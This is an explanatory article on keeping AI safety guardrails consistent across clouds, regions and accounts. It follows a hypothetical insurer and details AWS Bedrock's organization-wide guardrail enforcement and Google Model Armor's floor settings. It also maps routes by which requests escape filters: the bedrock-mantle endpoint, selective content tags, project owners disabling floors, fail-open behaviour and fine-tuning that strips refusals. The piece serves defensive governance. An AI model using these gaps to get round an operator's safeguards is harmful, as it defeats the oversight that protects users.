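# Keeping AI Safety Settings Consistent Across Regions, Accounts and Applications

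## How one model comes to have many sets of safeguards

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train these models and sell access to them through their own websites and phone apps, through a programming interface (API) that lets other companies' software send requests, and through cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure, which rent out computing power from data centres around the world. Anyone who offers a model to users also puts limits on it. Some of those limits are part of the model, but many are instructions, filters and account rules that someone has to set up again for each of these routes. Two people who ask nominally the same model the same question can therefore get different treatment, depending on which app they use and which safeguards its owner has switched on.

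### The layers and who controls them

Developers describe safeguards as layers. In June 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, distinguished between training a model to behave well, detecting and blocking misuse, and controlling who gets access. In *Silent Updates*, a study of what AI companies disclose about changes to their services, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) sort changes by whether they happen in the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), in the system around the model, or in the user interface. They argue that current regulation applies mainly to the weights, although many changes happen in the surrounding system. Five layers are enough to compare one deployment (a configured instance of a model) with another.

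| Layer | Who usually controls it | What happens on a new host |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developer | Comes with the weights |
| System prompt | Whoever builds the application | Stays behind; the new application needs its own |
| Guardrails | Host and customer, sometimes the developer | Depends on the host's defaults |
| Account checks | Developer, host or both | The host's own rules apply, and the developer may keep a veto |
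| Monitoring for abuse | Host, sometimes with the developer | Depends on the model and the contract |

Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, and because that behaviour is stored in the weights, it is copied with them. This is clearest with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI released two in August 2025. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that the models follow OpenAI's safety policies by default, but that some businesses will have to add their own safeguards to match the protections on models OpenAI serves itself. OpenAI also cannot withdraw a released model from someone who misuses it. Further training can remove the refusals, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that a few dozen harmful examples are sometimes enough.

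A popular open-weight model may have many hosts. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) found that 23 of the 29 providers they examined in late 2025 offered DeepSeek-V3/R1, a Chinese open-weight family. They treat each provider's version as a separate service because providers differ in speed, price and the safety filters they apply. Hosts may also run the same model at different numerical precisions, and not all disclose which they use. Abraham and Bucknall found that Together AI discloses the precision at which it runs the larger OpenAI model, while Groq does not.

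A system prompt is text that an application places before the user's first message to tell the model how to behave. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, as of November 2026 the company's web, desktop and mobile apps put one at the start of every conversation, and updates to these prompts do not apply to the API. A company that builds an application on the API has to write its own. It cannot simply copy Anthropic's, because Anthropic publishes only one version for each current model and uses unpublished versions in many chats.

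A company that builds an application on the API starts with a blank system prompt and takes on responsibility for safety. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, warned that many of the protections in consumer apps may be missing when another company reaches the model through the API, and found little or no published research on how well builders replace them. As of June 2026, Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* suggests measures such as requiring users to sign up, attaching an ID to each user, turning on extra filters that Anthropic supplies free, and having people review flagged prompts. Builders choose which measures to use, though Anthropic may suspend those that break its usage policy.

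Guardrails are filters outside the model that check prompts or responses and can block, mask or flag them. In June 2026, Microsoft described a guardrail in Foundry, its Azure service for building applications on AI models, as a bundle of controls. Each control specifies a risk, a point at which to scan for it and an action to take. Models that Microsoft sells itself come with a default guardrail, which customers may switch off only with Microsoft's approval. As of June 2026, the default blocked material of medium or high severity in four categories (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm) in both prompts and responses. Abraham and Bucknall point out that OpenAI's own API lacks this filter, so a request to a GPT model passes through it on Foundry but not when sent to the same model through OpenAI's API.

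The default does not cover every model in Foundry. Microsoft also offers Anthropic's Claude models there, but as of June 2026 it provided no built-in content filtering for them at deployment and told customers to configure it themselves. A team that had deployed only GPT models in Foundry could easily assume that Claude models were filtered by default too.

Filters that the developer runs carry over more easily between platforms. Claude Fable 5 has additional classifiers that can refuse requests with both harmless and dangerous uses, and Microsoft listed them in June 2026 as part of the model's behaviour in Foundry. It probably helps that Anthropic runs the model there itself, as Microsoft explained in July 2026. AWS customers have two ways to access Claude. AWS runs it on Amazon Bedrock, its service for AI models, while Anthropic operates Claude Platform on AWS. AWS cautioned in May 2026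 that the two differ significantly in features.

Account checks decide who may use a model. Anthropic announced on November 9 that Claude Mythos 5.2 has the same capabilities as Claude Fable 5.2 but is open only to organizations that have passed its verification programmes (*Claude Platform release notes*, 2026). For earlier Mythos models, Anthropic itself decided who got access, even when customers came through Foundry. The host and the customer handle other checks. According to Google in November 2026, a Google Cloud customer has to accept extra safety terms before using the most capable outside models, and one person with the right permission accepts them once for a whole project.

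Monitoring for abuse happens during or after use, and who does it can differ for the same model. As of November 2026, both Google and AWS kept prompts to Claude Fable 5, and the responses, for up to 30 days. Google required customers to share this data with Anthropic. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS may have its own staff review flagged traffic but does not pass the stored data to Anthropic. Logging can also depend on the customer's contract. For its ordinary models, Google by default exempts customers that have negotiated a master agreement from the prompt logging that customers on its standard terms accept. Anthropic has tried to narrow these gaps. In September 2026, Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reported a plan to phase in equivalent data controls for businesses that buy Claude directly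 and those that buy it through a cloud partner.

### One company, 360 configurations

A hypothetical insurer, Tarn Mutual, has built 30 applications on AI models, including a claims assistant, a call-centre tool and a translator for policy documents. It has customers on several continents and runs the applications in four regions. A region is a geographic group of data centres in which a cloud service keeps its own settings. The insurer uses three clouds to avoid depending on one supplier. This is realistic for Claude, which was available through AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft as of May 2026, according to Anthropic's *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are*.

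Tarn has more than one account with each cloud because departments opened their own over the years, partly to keep budgets apart. AWS works with accounts, Google Cloud with projects, and Azure with subscriptions that contain resources. Each of these units has its own permissions and often its own safety settings, and each can contain deployments. Microsoft training material from June 2026 defined a deployment as a specific instance of a model with its own name and endpoint, which is the network address where an application sends its requests. The customer chooses the deployment's name, which need not match the model's. A deployment called "claims-test" may be serving real policyholders, and its name doesn't show which model it uses.

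If all 30 applications run in four regions on each of three clouds, Tarn has 30 × 4 × 3 = 360 configurations to keep safe. The true number will differ. For example, Foundry supported Claude in only two regions as of June 2026, and using two regions there would reduce the total to 30 × (4 + 4 + 2) = 300. An application that uses two models would increase the total, because it needs two deployments in each place.

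Tarn's claims assistant uses the same OpenAI model and system prompt on Azure and on Bedrock, both in Europe. The Azure deployment still has Microsoft's default guardrail, but the team hasn't attached one on Bedrock. A policyholder pastes in a threatening letter from a neighbour, which describes in some detail what the neighbour intends to do, and asks for a summary to support a claim.

On Azure the guardrail scans the prompt and blocks the request if its classifier rates the violence as medium or high, so the policyholder gets an error message instead of a summary. On Bedrock the prompt goes to the model without that scan. The model's training and Tarn's system prompt now mostly determine the answer, and the model will probably write the summary. The monitoring differs too. As of November 2026, AWS kept flagged traffic to this kind of model for up to 30 days for automated analysis, unless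 the customer had arranged otherwise. On Azure, according to the Frontier Model Forum's 2025 account, authorized Microsoft employees may assess flagged content in difficult cases.

In this case, the customer was better off without the guardrail. But the next user might want help writing such a letter and have found a wording that gets past the model's training. The Azure guardrail could catch this in either the prompt or the response, while the Bedrock deployment has no guardrail to catch it. Tarn could reasonably prefer either arrangement for its claims assistant, but while it uses both, it cannot truthfully tell a regulator that the assistant filters violent content.

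### Intended and unintended variation

Some of the differences among Tarn's 360 configurations are justified. The law may forbid something in one country and allow it in another. Doctors who assess injury claims need frank descriptions of wounds and self-harm that would be inappropriate in an app for teenagers, and a service for adults can permit more than a service that children use. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of giving verified medical researchers a model with fewer restrictions on discussing pathogens so that they can work on vaccines. It also lists geographic restrictions as an ordinary way to control access. In all these cases, someone decided, for a reason, to treat an identifiable group of users differently.

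Some variation is unintended, and much of it comes from defaults. For example, a team that moves from GPT to Claude inside Foundry can lose a filter it didn't know it had. Missing features also cause unintended variation. As of June 2026, Foundry's guardrails did not cover prompts to audio models such as Whisper, and some controls still in preview worked on plain models but had no effect on agents (models that can use tools and take actions). A customer could select one of these controls for an agent and reasonably believe it was working.

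People also forget about accounts and models. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on April 20, 2026, but Abraham and Bucknall found it on Bedrock's list until September 10, 143 days later. Li and colleagues also saw continuing traffic to older open-weight models after their successors were released. There are good reasons to keep an old version, such as the cost of testing a new one. But a Tarn department whose pilot project ended two years ago may have left an endpoint open, with safety settings from that time and no one reading the warnings.

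Configuration drift is the gradual departure of live settings from the intended ones, and it can happen without bad faith. In an older version of the Foundry portal that Microsoft still documented in June 2026, a customer could turn off content filtering for a single endpoint, either when creating it or later with a toggle. An engineer might do this to find out why a harmless test kept failing, fix the test, and forget to turn the filter back on. Nothing breaks when a filter is off, so nobody complains. With enough configurations, this is nearly certain to happen somewhere. If each of Tarn's 360 configurations had a 1% chance per month of such a slip, independently of the others, the chance of at least one in a given month would be 1 − 0.99³⁶⁰, or about 97%.

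Suppliers can also cause drift. DeepSeek kept the model name "deepseek-chat" for nineteen months while moving it through ten documented releases, according to Abraham and Bucknall. They also looked at seven companies that run both a chatbot and an API, and none disclosed which dated version of its model the chatbot was using. Tarn's deployment could therefore come to behave differently from the one it approved, even if Tarn changed no settings.

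### Consistency as a common minimum

A useful definition of consistency is that every configuration meets a common minimum. Suppose the company sets a minimum strictness *m<sub>j</sub>* for each requirement *j*, and *s<sub>j</sub>(c)* is the strictness in configuration *c*. The company is consistent if *s<sub>j</sub>(c)* ≥ *m<sub>j</sub>* for every requirement and every configuration. This is more useful than making all 360 configurations identical, which would remove the unintended differences but would also impose the teenagers' limits on the doctors or give the teenagers the doctors' freedom. Identical settings would require *s<sub>j</sub>(c)* to be the same for every *c*. That condition is much more restrictive but has little to do with safety, because 360 deployments with no filter at all would satisfy it.

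Under this definition, if Tarn's minimum is to block descriptions of self-harm at medium severity, the doctors' tool falls below it. Tarn can write an exception into the minimum, for instance by allowing a looser filter when an account check confirms that the user is a clinician, or it can lower the minimum for everyone. Leaving the exception unwritten is the worst choice, because a later reviewer couldn't tell the doctors' tool from a deployment that has drifted.

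Strictness is also harder to compare than the formula suggests. In Foundry, a threshold of "Low" catches the most because it flags everything from low severity upwards, yet Microsoft's June 2026 documentation labelled it the least restrictive setting and "High" the most restrictive. An administrator who trusted the labels would loosen the filter while trying to tighten it. Clouds also use different categories and classifiers, so "medium" on one may not match "medium" on another.

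Settings also don't fully determine what users receive. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) reports that one Claude model's output varied more through Anthropic's API than through Bedrock at the same settings, and *Not the Same Protector* (2026) found that protective behaviour differed by access route in every model tested. To check whether its minimum safeguards hold, a company therefore has to send test requests through each route as well as read the configuration files.

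## Amazon Bedrock: a central guardrail added to every account's requests

Tarn's claims assistant ran without a filter on Amazon Bedrock because its team had never attached a guardrail there. AWS now lets a company make up for such omissions centrally, through a feature that became generally available on April 3, 2026 (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards*, 2026). The company's security team chooses a guardrail, and Bedrock runs it on the model requests of every account the security team selects, even if the developers in those accounts have set up nothing. This is an organization-level mandate, a central safeguard meant to bind every account. AWS applies it by inline enforcement, which means Bedrock checks each request as it processes it.

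An AWS organization is structured as a tree. Accounts belong to organizational units, which are groups such as "Claims" or "Europe", and the units belong to a single root. Administrators run the whole organization from one account, called the management account. A policy attached at any point applies to every account below it.

### Setting up the mandate

AWS explained the procedure in *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements* (2026), a tutorial from January, when the feature was still in preview. At Tarn it would go like this:

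1. The security team creates a guardrail in the management account and chooses its filters. These can cover harmful content, banned topics, banned words and sensitive information, and can check whether an answer is grounded in the source text that the application supplied.
2. The team fixes a numbered version, because Bedrock will not enforce a draft. A version never changes after its creation, so nobody in a member account can loosen it.
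3. The team grants access on both sides. A policy on the guardrail has to let the member accounts use it, and the roles under which their applications run need permission to call it. A guardrail that spreads its own work over several regions needs further permissions for each destination, according to AWS's *Using resource-based policies for guardrails*.
4. In AWS Organizations, the service that manages the tree, the team switches on Bedrock policies and writes one that names the guardrail and its version.
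5. It attaches the policy to the root, a unit or a single account. AWS recommends starting with a few accounts.
6. It looks up the effective policy for some representative accounts. This is the result of combining all the policies that reach an account from above. The team then sends test requests from those accounts and looks in the responses for details of the enforced guardrail.

A small mistake does the most damage in the fourth step. As of August 2026, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock policies* warned that an incorrect or malformed identifier makes every Bedrock call fail across the accounts that the policy targets. One wrong character could stop Tarn's claims assistant, call-centre tool and translator at once. An outage is still safer than a missing filter, because people notice it much sooner. (Some other products let the customer choose whether to block or allow requests when a filter fails.)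 But AWS's launch post, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails supports cross-account safeguards with centralized control and management*, lists both unenforced safeguards and unusable models among the effects of a wrong identifier, so the absence of an outage doesn't prove that the guardrail is running.

### The policy file

The policy is a short text file in JSON, a common format for structured data. This one would impose version 3 of a guardrail on requests in Frankfurt:

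```json
{
  "bedrock": {
    "guardrail_inference": {
      "eu-central-1": {
        "config_1": {
          "identifier": {
            "@@assign": "arn:aws:bedrock:eu-central-1:111122223333:guardrail/tarn0example:3"
          },
          "selective_content_guarding": {
            "messages": { "@@assign": "comprehensive" },
            "system": { "@@assign": "comprehensive" }
          },
          "model_enforcement": {
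            "excluded_models": { "@@assign": ["amazon.titan-embed-text-v2:0"] },
            "included_models": { "@@assign": ["ALL"] }
          }
        }
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The two outer labels, `bedrock` and `guardrail_inference`, mark this as a Bedrock policy about enforcing guardrails. The next two are the region and `config_1`, a name for the group of settings below it.

In AWS's organization policies, the operator `@@assign` sets a value and replaces any value that an account would have inherited for the same setting from higher up the tree. A policy on the "Claims" unit could therefore replace the root's guardrail with a weaker one. Departments can't do this themselves, because only the management account or an administrator it has appointed may manage these policies. But the central team could do it by accident, so it makes sense to check the effective policy after every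 change.

The `identifier` is required. It contains the region, the management account number, the guardrail ID and, after the last colon, the version. The management account must own the guardrail, and the guardrail must be in the region named in the policy.

The next group, `selective_content_guarding`, controls whether Bedrock follows content tags, which developers can put around the part of a request that guardrails should check. If an application sends fifty pages of Tarn's own policy wording with one question from a customer, tagging only the question avoids paying to filter the rest. The group has two settings, `system` for system prompts and `messages` for the conversation. Both default to `comprehensive`, which makes Bedrock ignore the tags and check everything, while `selective` makes it follow the tags.

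When a request has no tags, a selective rule for messages checks all of them, but a selective rule for system prompts checks nothing. AWS's sample file uses `selective` for system prompts. If Tarn copied the file and the claims assistant placed a policyholder's letter in the system prompt without tags, the central guardrail would skip the letter.

Selective checking also lets a developer tag one harmless sentence and leave the rest of a message unchecked. AWS warned about this in its January tutorial, which told administrators to set an older version of the option, `input_tags`, to "ignore". But the sample file directly below set it to "honor", so anyone who copied the sample got the setting AWS had advised against. In the launch post, AWS called `comprehensive` the safer default and suggested `selective` only for callers the company trusts to tag the right content.

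The last group, `model_enforcement`, sets which models the guardrail covers. Without this group, the guardrail covers all models. If a model is on both the included and excluded lists, it is excluded. Using `ALL` is safer than naming models individually, because a list of names leaves out new models until somebody adds them.

Embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers that applications use to search documents, may need to be excluded because they don't support guardrails. In January, AWS noted that a request to such a model under an enforced guardrail would return an error. That is probably why AWS's sample policy excludes two embedding models. Without such an exclusion, Tarn's document search might stop working. But the same field can exempt a chat model, and every application in the affected accounts could then use that model without the central filter.

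### How the guardrails combine

Guardrails can apply at three levels. The central team sets one for the organization, an account's administrator can enforce another on all requests from that account, and an application can name a third in its request. When all three are present, Bedrock runs all three. If they contain the same control at different strengths, the most restrictive one takes precedence. The combination is additive, so a lower level can add restrictions but cannot remove them, unlike in Google's Model Armor, where a project can replace the central minimum.

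In the notation used earlier for Tarn's minimum, the strictness of requirement *j* in configuration *c* becomes

*s<sub>j</sub>(c)* = max(*s<sub>j</sub>*<sup>org</sup>, *s<sub>j</sub>*<sup>account</sup>, *s<sub>j</sub>*<sup>app</sup>) ≥ *s<sub>j</sub>*<sup>org</sup>.

If the organization's guardrail is at least as strict as the minimum *m<sub>j</sub>*, every configuration it covers meets the minimum, whatever the departments do. The central team no longer has to read each application's filter settings to confirm this, but it still has to know which configurations the guardrail covers.

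Exceptions become harder to make under this rule. Tarn's doctors need frank descriptions of self-harm, but their developers can't loosen the filter for them. The central team has to give the doctors' tool its own account and attach a different policy with a more permissive guardrail, which also puts the exception in writing. A policy can't target anything smaller than an account, so if the doctors' tool shares an account with a public chatbot, one of them has to move.

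### What stacking costs

Every filter blocks some harmless requests by mistake, and with additive combination one mistaken guardrail is enough to block a request. If guardrail *i* wrongly blocks a fraction *f<sub>i</sub>* of harmless requests and the errors are independent, the combined fraction is

1 − (1 − *f*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *f*<sub>2</sub>)(1 − *f*<sub>3</sub>).

With three guardrails at 2% each, this gives 1 − 0.98³ = 0.0588, or about 5.9%. Together, they would block about 588 of Tarn's 10,000 harmless requests a day, compared with 200 for a single guardrail.

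Wrongful blocks affect agents more, because one task can involve many model calls. Suppose an agent needs ten calls to handle a harmless claim, and errors are also independent between calls. At least one call would be wrongly blocked in about 18% of claims with one guardrail (1 − 0.98¹⁰) and about 45% with three (1 − 0.98³⁰).

The assumption that the guardrails' errors are independent is a strong one. If all three guardrails wrongly block the same requests, the combined rate for a single request stays at 2%, and if their errors never overlap, it reaches 6%. Three Bedrock guardrails with the same violence filter at the same setting would probably make nearly the same decisions, so the true rate could be close to 2%.

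The same overlap reduces the benefit of adding guardrails. In its April announcement, AWS advertised that its guardrails block up to 88% of harmful text and images. Three independent filters that each caught 88% would miss only about 0.2% of the harmful material (0.12³), while three near-copies of one filter would miss close to 12%. A second guardrail helps most when it looks for something the first does not, but that is also when it adds the most mistakes of its own. Tarn would do best to limit the central guardrail to a few rules that suit every department, and leave bans on particular topics to the applications that need them.

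Each enforced guardrail also adds to a department's costs, because AWS charges for it according to the safeguards it contains. Its usage counts towards the quotas of the account that made the request, so a guardrail that Tarn's security team imposes can use up the call-centre department's quota on a busy day. AWS advises customers to check their limits before enforcing a guardrail.

### Regions that the policy leaves out

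A guardrail works only in the region where the team created it, so Tarn needs four guardrails, four versions and four policy entries to cover its four regions. Because versions cannot change, tightening one filter means publishing four new versions and editing all four entries. If the team updates only three regions, the fourth keeps the looser filter, which is the configuration drift the central guardrail was meant to prevent.

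The policy also has no entry for regions that nobody thought to add. Bedrock opened in five more regions on November 18, 2025, including Cape Town and Calgary, according to AWS's *Document history for the Amazon Bedrock User Guide*. A month earlier, AWS had begun enabling access to all Bedrock models by default for anyone with the right permissions. A Tarn developer with broad permissions could therefore call a model in Calgary without any central filter checking the request, unless the company blocks the regions it doesn't use.

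Bedrock's models sometimes become available in a region before its guardrails do. Bedrock arrived in Melbourne on July 31, 2025, but AWS did not record guardrails as generally available there until September 29. During those two months, the safest choice for a company with a mandatory filter would have been not to use Bedrock in the Melbourne region.

Automated reasoning checks, which AWS introduced in August 2025 to test the accuracy of a model's answers, cannot be part of the mandate in any region. AWS doesn't support them in enforced guardrails, and its January tutorial warned that including them would cause failures when applications ran. Tarn might want these checks on every answer about what a policy covers, but each application team would have to add them itself. On December 2, *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) described a newer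 AWS service that applies automated reasoning to the actions of AI agents, but that service is separate from Bedrock's guardrail mandate.

### The endpoint without guardrails

Bedrock accepts requests at two kinds of endpoint, and as of August 2026 guardrails worked at only one of them. The older is bedrock-runtime. AWS added the newer one, bedrock-mantle, in December 2025 so that companies could move applications written for OpenAI's API to Bedrock by changing little more than the web address and the key. In August 2026, AWS's *Endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock* compared the two as follows.

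| Feature | bedrock-runtime | bedrock-mantle |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails | Yes | No |
| Routing of requests across regions | Yes | No |
| Tools that run on AWS's side, such as web search | No | Yes |
| Long-running background requests | No | Yes |
| Several projects in one account | No | Yes |

This seems to conflict with AWS's announcements, which describe the central guardrail as covering all model requests in Bedrock. The endpoint comparison is more specific, so it is the safer guide. If bedrock-mantle does not support guardrails, a central guardrail cannot protect requests sent there. AWS's suggested test wouldn't reveal the problem, because the four operations listed in the January tutorial exist only on bedrock-runtime. An administrator could complete every step and see the guardrail block a test request while some applications still send requests that it doesn't check.

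In June 2026, two months after the mandate's launch, AWS recommended bedrock-mantle, the endpoint without guardrails, for new applications. On August 15 it switched its recommendation to bedrock-runtime, and it now lists guardrails among the reasons to choose that endpoint. Existing applications do not have to move, so a tool that a Tarn team built in June on AWS's advice may still be sending its requests to bedrock-mantle.

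Finding such tools was difficult at first. In the spring, a customer asked on AWS's forum why calls to bedrock-mantle were missing from the logs of model requests. The accepted answer was that the endpoint did not support those logs, but that the calls should still appear in CloudTrail, AWS's record of account activity (*bedrock mantle endpoint activity missing from cloudwatch model invocation logs*). AWS did not add usage metrics for the endpoint until June 1 (*Amazon Bedrock adds Amazon CloudWatch metrics for OpenAI- and Anthropic-compatible APIs*, 2026). Administrators can now use both the metrics and CloudTrail to see which accounts are using the endpoint (*Monitor the bedrock-mantle endpoint*).

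A company can also deny access to the endpoint centrally with a service control policy, which limits what an organization's accounts may do, regardless of the permissions their own administrators grant. Bedrock-mantle has its own permissions, and AWS lists `bedrock-mantle:CreateInference` as the one for requesting model output. Tarn's policy has to deny that action by name. AWS's sample policy for restricting a model across an organization, in *Identity-based policy examples for Amazon Bedrock*, denies only actions that begin with `bedrock:`, so a company that copied it would leave the bedrock-mantle endpoint open.

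Many developers may have access without having asked for it. The security company Sonrai notes in *Cracks in the Bedrock* that AWS added `CreateInference` to AmazonBedrockLimitedAccess, a ready-made set of permissions. Sonrai also found that AWS had not fully enforced some central denials on this endpoint between December 4, 2025 and January 26, 2026. AWS fixed the fault and found no affected customers, and Sonrai confirmed the fix in February. Service control policies still don't apply to the management account, so Tarn should not run applications there.

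Denying the endpoint means giving up web search, background requests and any models that AWS offers only on bedrock-mantle. A service control policy can refer to particular models, so Tarn could instead block every model on the endpoint except one that it can't get elsewhere, and require the team that uses that model to filter the text itself. Since June 16, 2026, applications have been able to run individual guardrail checks at any point and decide what to do with the scores, as AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026) describes. But this protection is voluntary, because developers have to add the calls and can later remove them.

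The size of this gap also depends on the region. According to AWS's *Regional availability by endpoints*, in late August 2026 bedrock-runtime was available in every region that offered Bedrock, but bedrock-mantle was available in only some of them. Northern California, for example, had only bedrock-runtime, so an application there could not have bypassed the central guardrail through bedrock-mantle, as it could have in Virginia.

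### The European Sovereign Cloud and China

AWS's April announcement covered its commercial regions and GovCloud, which is for US government work. It did not mention the China regions, which local companies operate, or the European Sovereign Cloud, a separate cloud for customers that need their data and cloud operations to stay within the EU.

AWS publishes documentation on the mandate for both. The European Sovereign Cloud edition of *Amazon Bedrock policies* describes the feature as in preview. The January tutorial was a draft for customers of that cloud, which is why it has the older `input_tags` setting. A company on that cloud should expect the syntax to change and should not assume the file above will work.

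The Chinese edition of *Amazon Bedrock policies* is weak evidence that customers in China can use the mandate. It had no preview notice in August 2026, but it warned that features might differ in the China regions, and its sample policy is for a region in Virginia. AWS may have republished its general documentation.

Even if the feature works in both clouds, Tarn's existing policy will not apply there, because each cloud has its own accounts, which cannot join an organization in AWS's commercial cloud. Tarn would have to build a second organization with its own guardrails and policy. An insurer that only needs to keep its data in Europe can apply the mandate in Frankfurt and Ireland, which are ordinary commercial regions, without using the Sovereign Cloud.

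## Google Model Armor: a central minimum that a project can replace

Tarn's security team can also set central rules for its AI applications on Google Cloud, but a department may be able to replace them with weaker ones. The rules are part of Model Armor, which Google launched in February 2025 to screen prompts and responses. Google calls a central minimum of this kind a floor setting.

Google Cloud arranges a customer's projects in a tree much like AWS's. The organization is at the top, folders such as "Claims" are below it, and each folder holds projects, in which applications run. An administrator can set a floor at any of these levels. If the floors differ, the one set at the lowest level of the tree applies. This is an override, meaning that a more specific setting replaces a more general one, even if the specific one is weaker.

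### Templates and floor settings

A template is a saved set of filters. According to Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview*, as of October 2026 the filters could look for hate speech, harassment, sexual or dangerous content, malicious links, and sensitive data such as credit card numbers. Another detects prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its instructions or safety rules. For most filters, the customer picks a confidence level. "High" flags only near-certain violations, while "Low and above" flags anything even slightly suspicious, including many harmless messages.

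A template has no effect until an application uses it. The developer can name the template in each request to Google's Gemini models, or send the text to Model Armor separately and act on the result.

Floor settings do two separate jobs. They stop people from saving templates that are too weak, and they can screen live requests.

Suppose Tarn's floor requires the harassment filter at "Medium and above". If a developer tries to save a template with that filter at "High", Model Armor rejects it. Google Cloud's *Configure floor settings* explained in August 2026 that this check happens only when somebody creates or changes a template. A weak template that predates the floor stays in place, although customers who pay for the Premium or Enterprise tier of Google's Security Command Center get a high-severity alert about it. The check also skips the sensitive-data filter, according to the May 2026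 version of the same page, so Tarn can't use a floor to make every template check for card numbers.

In live screening, Model Armor applies the floor's filters to Gemini requests even when the application names no template, which would help a team that forgot to set up a filter. But as of August 2026, Google Cloud offered live screening only at the project level. Tarn could set an organization-wide floor to control which templates every department may save, and requests from applications that use no template would still go unscreened. If each of its 30 applications has its own project, the security team has to turn on live screening in all 30 projects.

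Google's wording could mislead customers about this. In October 2026, Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* told customers to set these floors only at the project level, but also said that floors provide organization-wide minimum standards. (The Agent Platform, formerly Vertex AI, is Google's service for building applications on AI models.) Before relying on an inherited floor, Tarn should send a forbidden test request from a project with no floor of its own.

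Floors have one practical advantage over Bedrock's guardrails. Google Cloud noted in November 2026 that customers manage floors globally, so one floor can serve all four of a project's regions, whereas Bedrock needs a separate guardrail in each.

### How a project replaces its folder's floor

In Google's example of an override, a folder's floor settings require the malicious-link filter. A project inside the folder has its own floor settings, which require detection of prompt injection and jailbreaks at medium confidence. In August 2026, Google Cloud concluded that every template in the project must include the injection filter, because project settings always take precedence. It did not say whether those templates still need the link filter. The July 2025 version of Google Cloud's *Model Armor floor settings* stated that they don't.

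This is surprising, because the two rules are compatible. A template can easily include both filters, and an additive system like Bedrock's would require both. In Model Armor, the project's floor replaces the folder's floor as a whole. The minimum for requirement *j* is therefore

- *f<sub>j</sub>*<sup>project</sup> if the project has its own floor,
- otherwise *f<sub>j</sub>*<sup>folder</sup> if the folder has one,
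- otherwise *f<sub>j</sub>*<sup>org</sup>.

If the project's floor leaves out a requirement, the project has no minimum for it, however strict the folder's was. Suppose Tarn's organization floor requires six filters, and the claims team wants one of them to be stricter. If the team writes a project floor containing only that filter, it drops the other five requirements.

A project's administrator has three choices:

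- **Inherit** keeps the floor from higher up the tree.
- **Custom** replaces it with the project's own floor, which can be stricter or weaker.
- **Disable** switches off the inherited floor, so no minimum applies to the project's templates or its Gemini requests.

Disabling a floor presumably leaves existing templates unchanged. But developers can then save a template with almost everything switched off, and Model Armor no longer checks requests that don't specify a template.

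Developers can also override a floor one request at a time. If a Gemini request names a template, Model Armor uses the template instead of the floor, as Google Cloud explained in October 2026. This is usually harmless, because new templates must be at least as strict as the floor. But a template saved before the floor existed may be less strict. A template may also lack the floor's screening for card numbers, because Model Armor doesn't compare that filter when it saves a template.

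### Recording violations without blocking them

Live screening has two modes. In "inspect only" mode, Model Armor records a violation in the customer's logs and lets the text through. In "inspect and block" mode, it also stops a violating prompt from reaching the model, or a violating response from reaching the user.

Google Cloud recommends starting with "inspect only", reading the logs and adjusting the filters before blocking anything. This is good advice because it lets a company see how many harmless messages the filters would block. If the filters flagged 300 of Tarn's 10,000 daily requests, and 280 of those were harmless, blocking would turn away 280 customers' messages to stop 20 bad ones.

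The danger is that a team never moves on to blocking. As of October 2026, the command that turned on live screening for Gemini started it in "inspect only" mode, and the team had to run a second command to block violations. A team that ran only the first would see an active floor with all the right filters. But if a policyholder pasted in a neighbour's threatening letter, the model would still receive it, and the only trace of the filter would be a log entry, if logging was on. Logging has a drawback for an insurer, because the logs can include customers' prompts, some of which describe injuries and illnesses.

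Templates also have modes, but Google Cloud doesn't list the mode among the reasons why a template violates a floor. It lists missing filters and lax confidence levels. A template with the right filters in "inspect only" mode may therefore pass the check and then replace a blocking floor in every request that names the template. Tarn should test this before it relies on the floor.

Even in blocking mode, some requests can get through unscreened. According to Google Cloud, the Agent Platform skips the check and continues if Model Armor is unreachable, has an internal error or isn't available in the region. This keeps the application running during an outage, but users won't notice that the filter is missing.

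### Who can lower the floor

Anyone with the `modelarmor.floorSettings.update` permission on a project can change its floor, even though the name "floor" suggests a minimum that nobody lower in the tree can reduce. In May 2026, Google Cloud wrote that floor settings help prevent developers from compromising security standards, but it had removed that sentence by August. Whether the claim is true at a particular company depends on who has this permission.

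According to Google Cloud's *Model Armor roles and permissions*, three ready-made roles included this permission as of September 2025: Owner, Security Center Admin and Model Armor Floor Setting Admin. The general Editor role did not include it, and neither did Model Armor Admin, although Google described that role as having full access to all Model Armor resources.

A Tarn developer with the Editor role can save templates but can't lower the floor those templates have to meet. The floor is only a default for a developer with the Owner role, who can replace or disable it in the project's settings.

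Some developers may be Owners even though nobody decided to give them that role. Whoever creates a project automatically becomes its Owner, as Google Cloud's *Access control for projects with IAM* stated in November 2026. When a company first sets up its organization, all its users can create projects by default, according to Google Cloud's *Managing default organization roles* in August 2026. If Tarn never changed these defaults, any employee could create a project, disable its floor and start sending requests to Gemini. Google warns that the default roles are not meant for regular operation.

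Google has used a stricter rule for model access. In August 2025, Google Cloud's *Control access to Model Garden models* described central policies on which models a company's projects may use. If a folder denied a model and a project allowed it, the denial took precedence. Google could presumably have designed floors the same way, letting projects add requirements but not remove them.

### The case for local control

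It makes sense to let projects set their own minimums because different applications need different filters. Google Cloud advises customers to tune each category and test it against typical traffic. For example, Tarn's fraud investigators might use a model to analyse suspicious emails, and a malicious-link filter would block the messages they need to examine.

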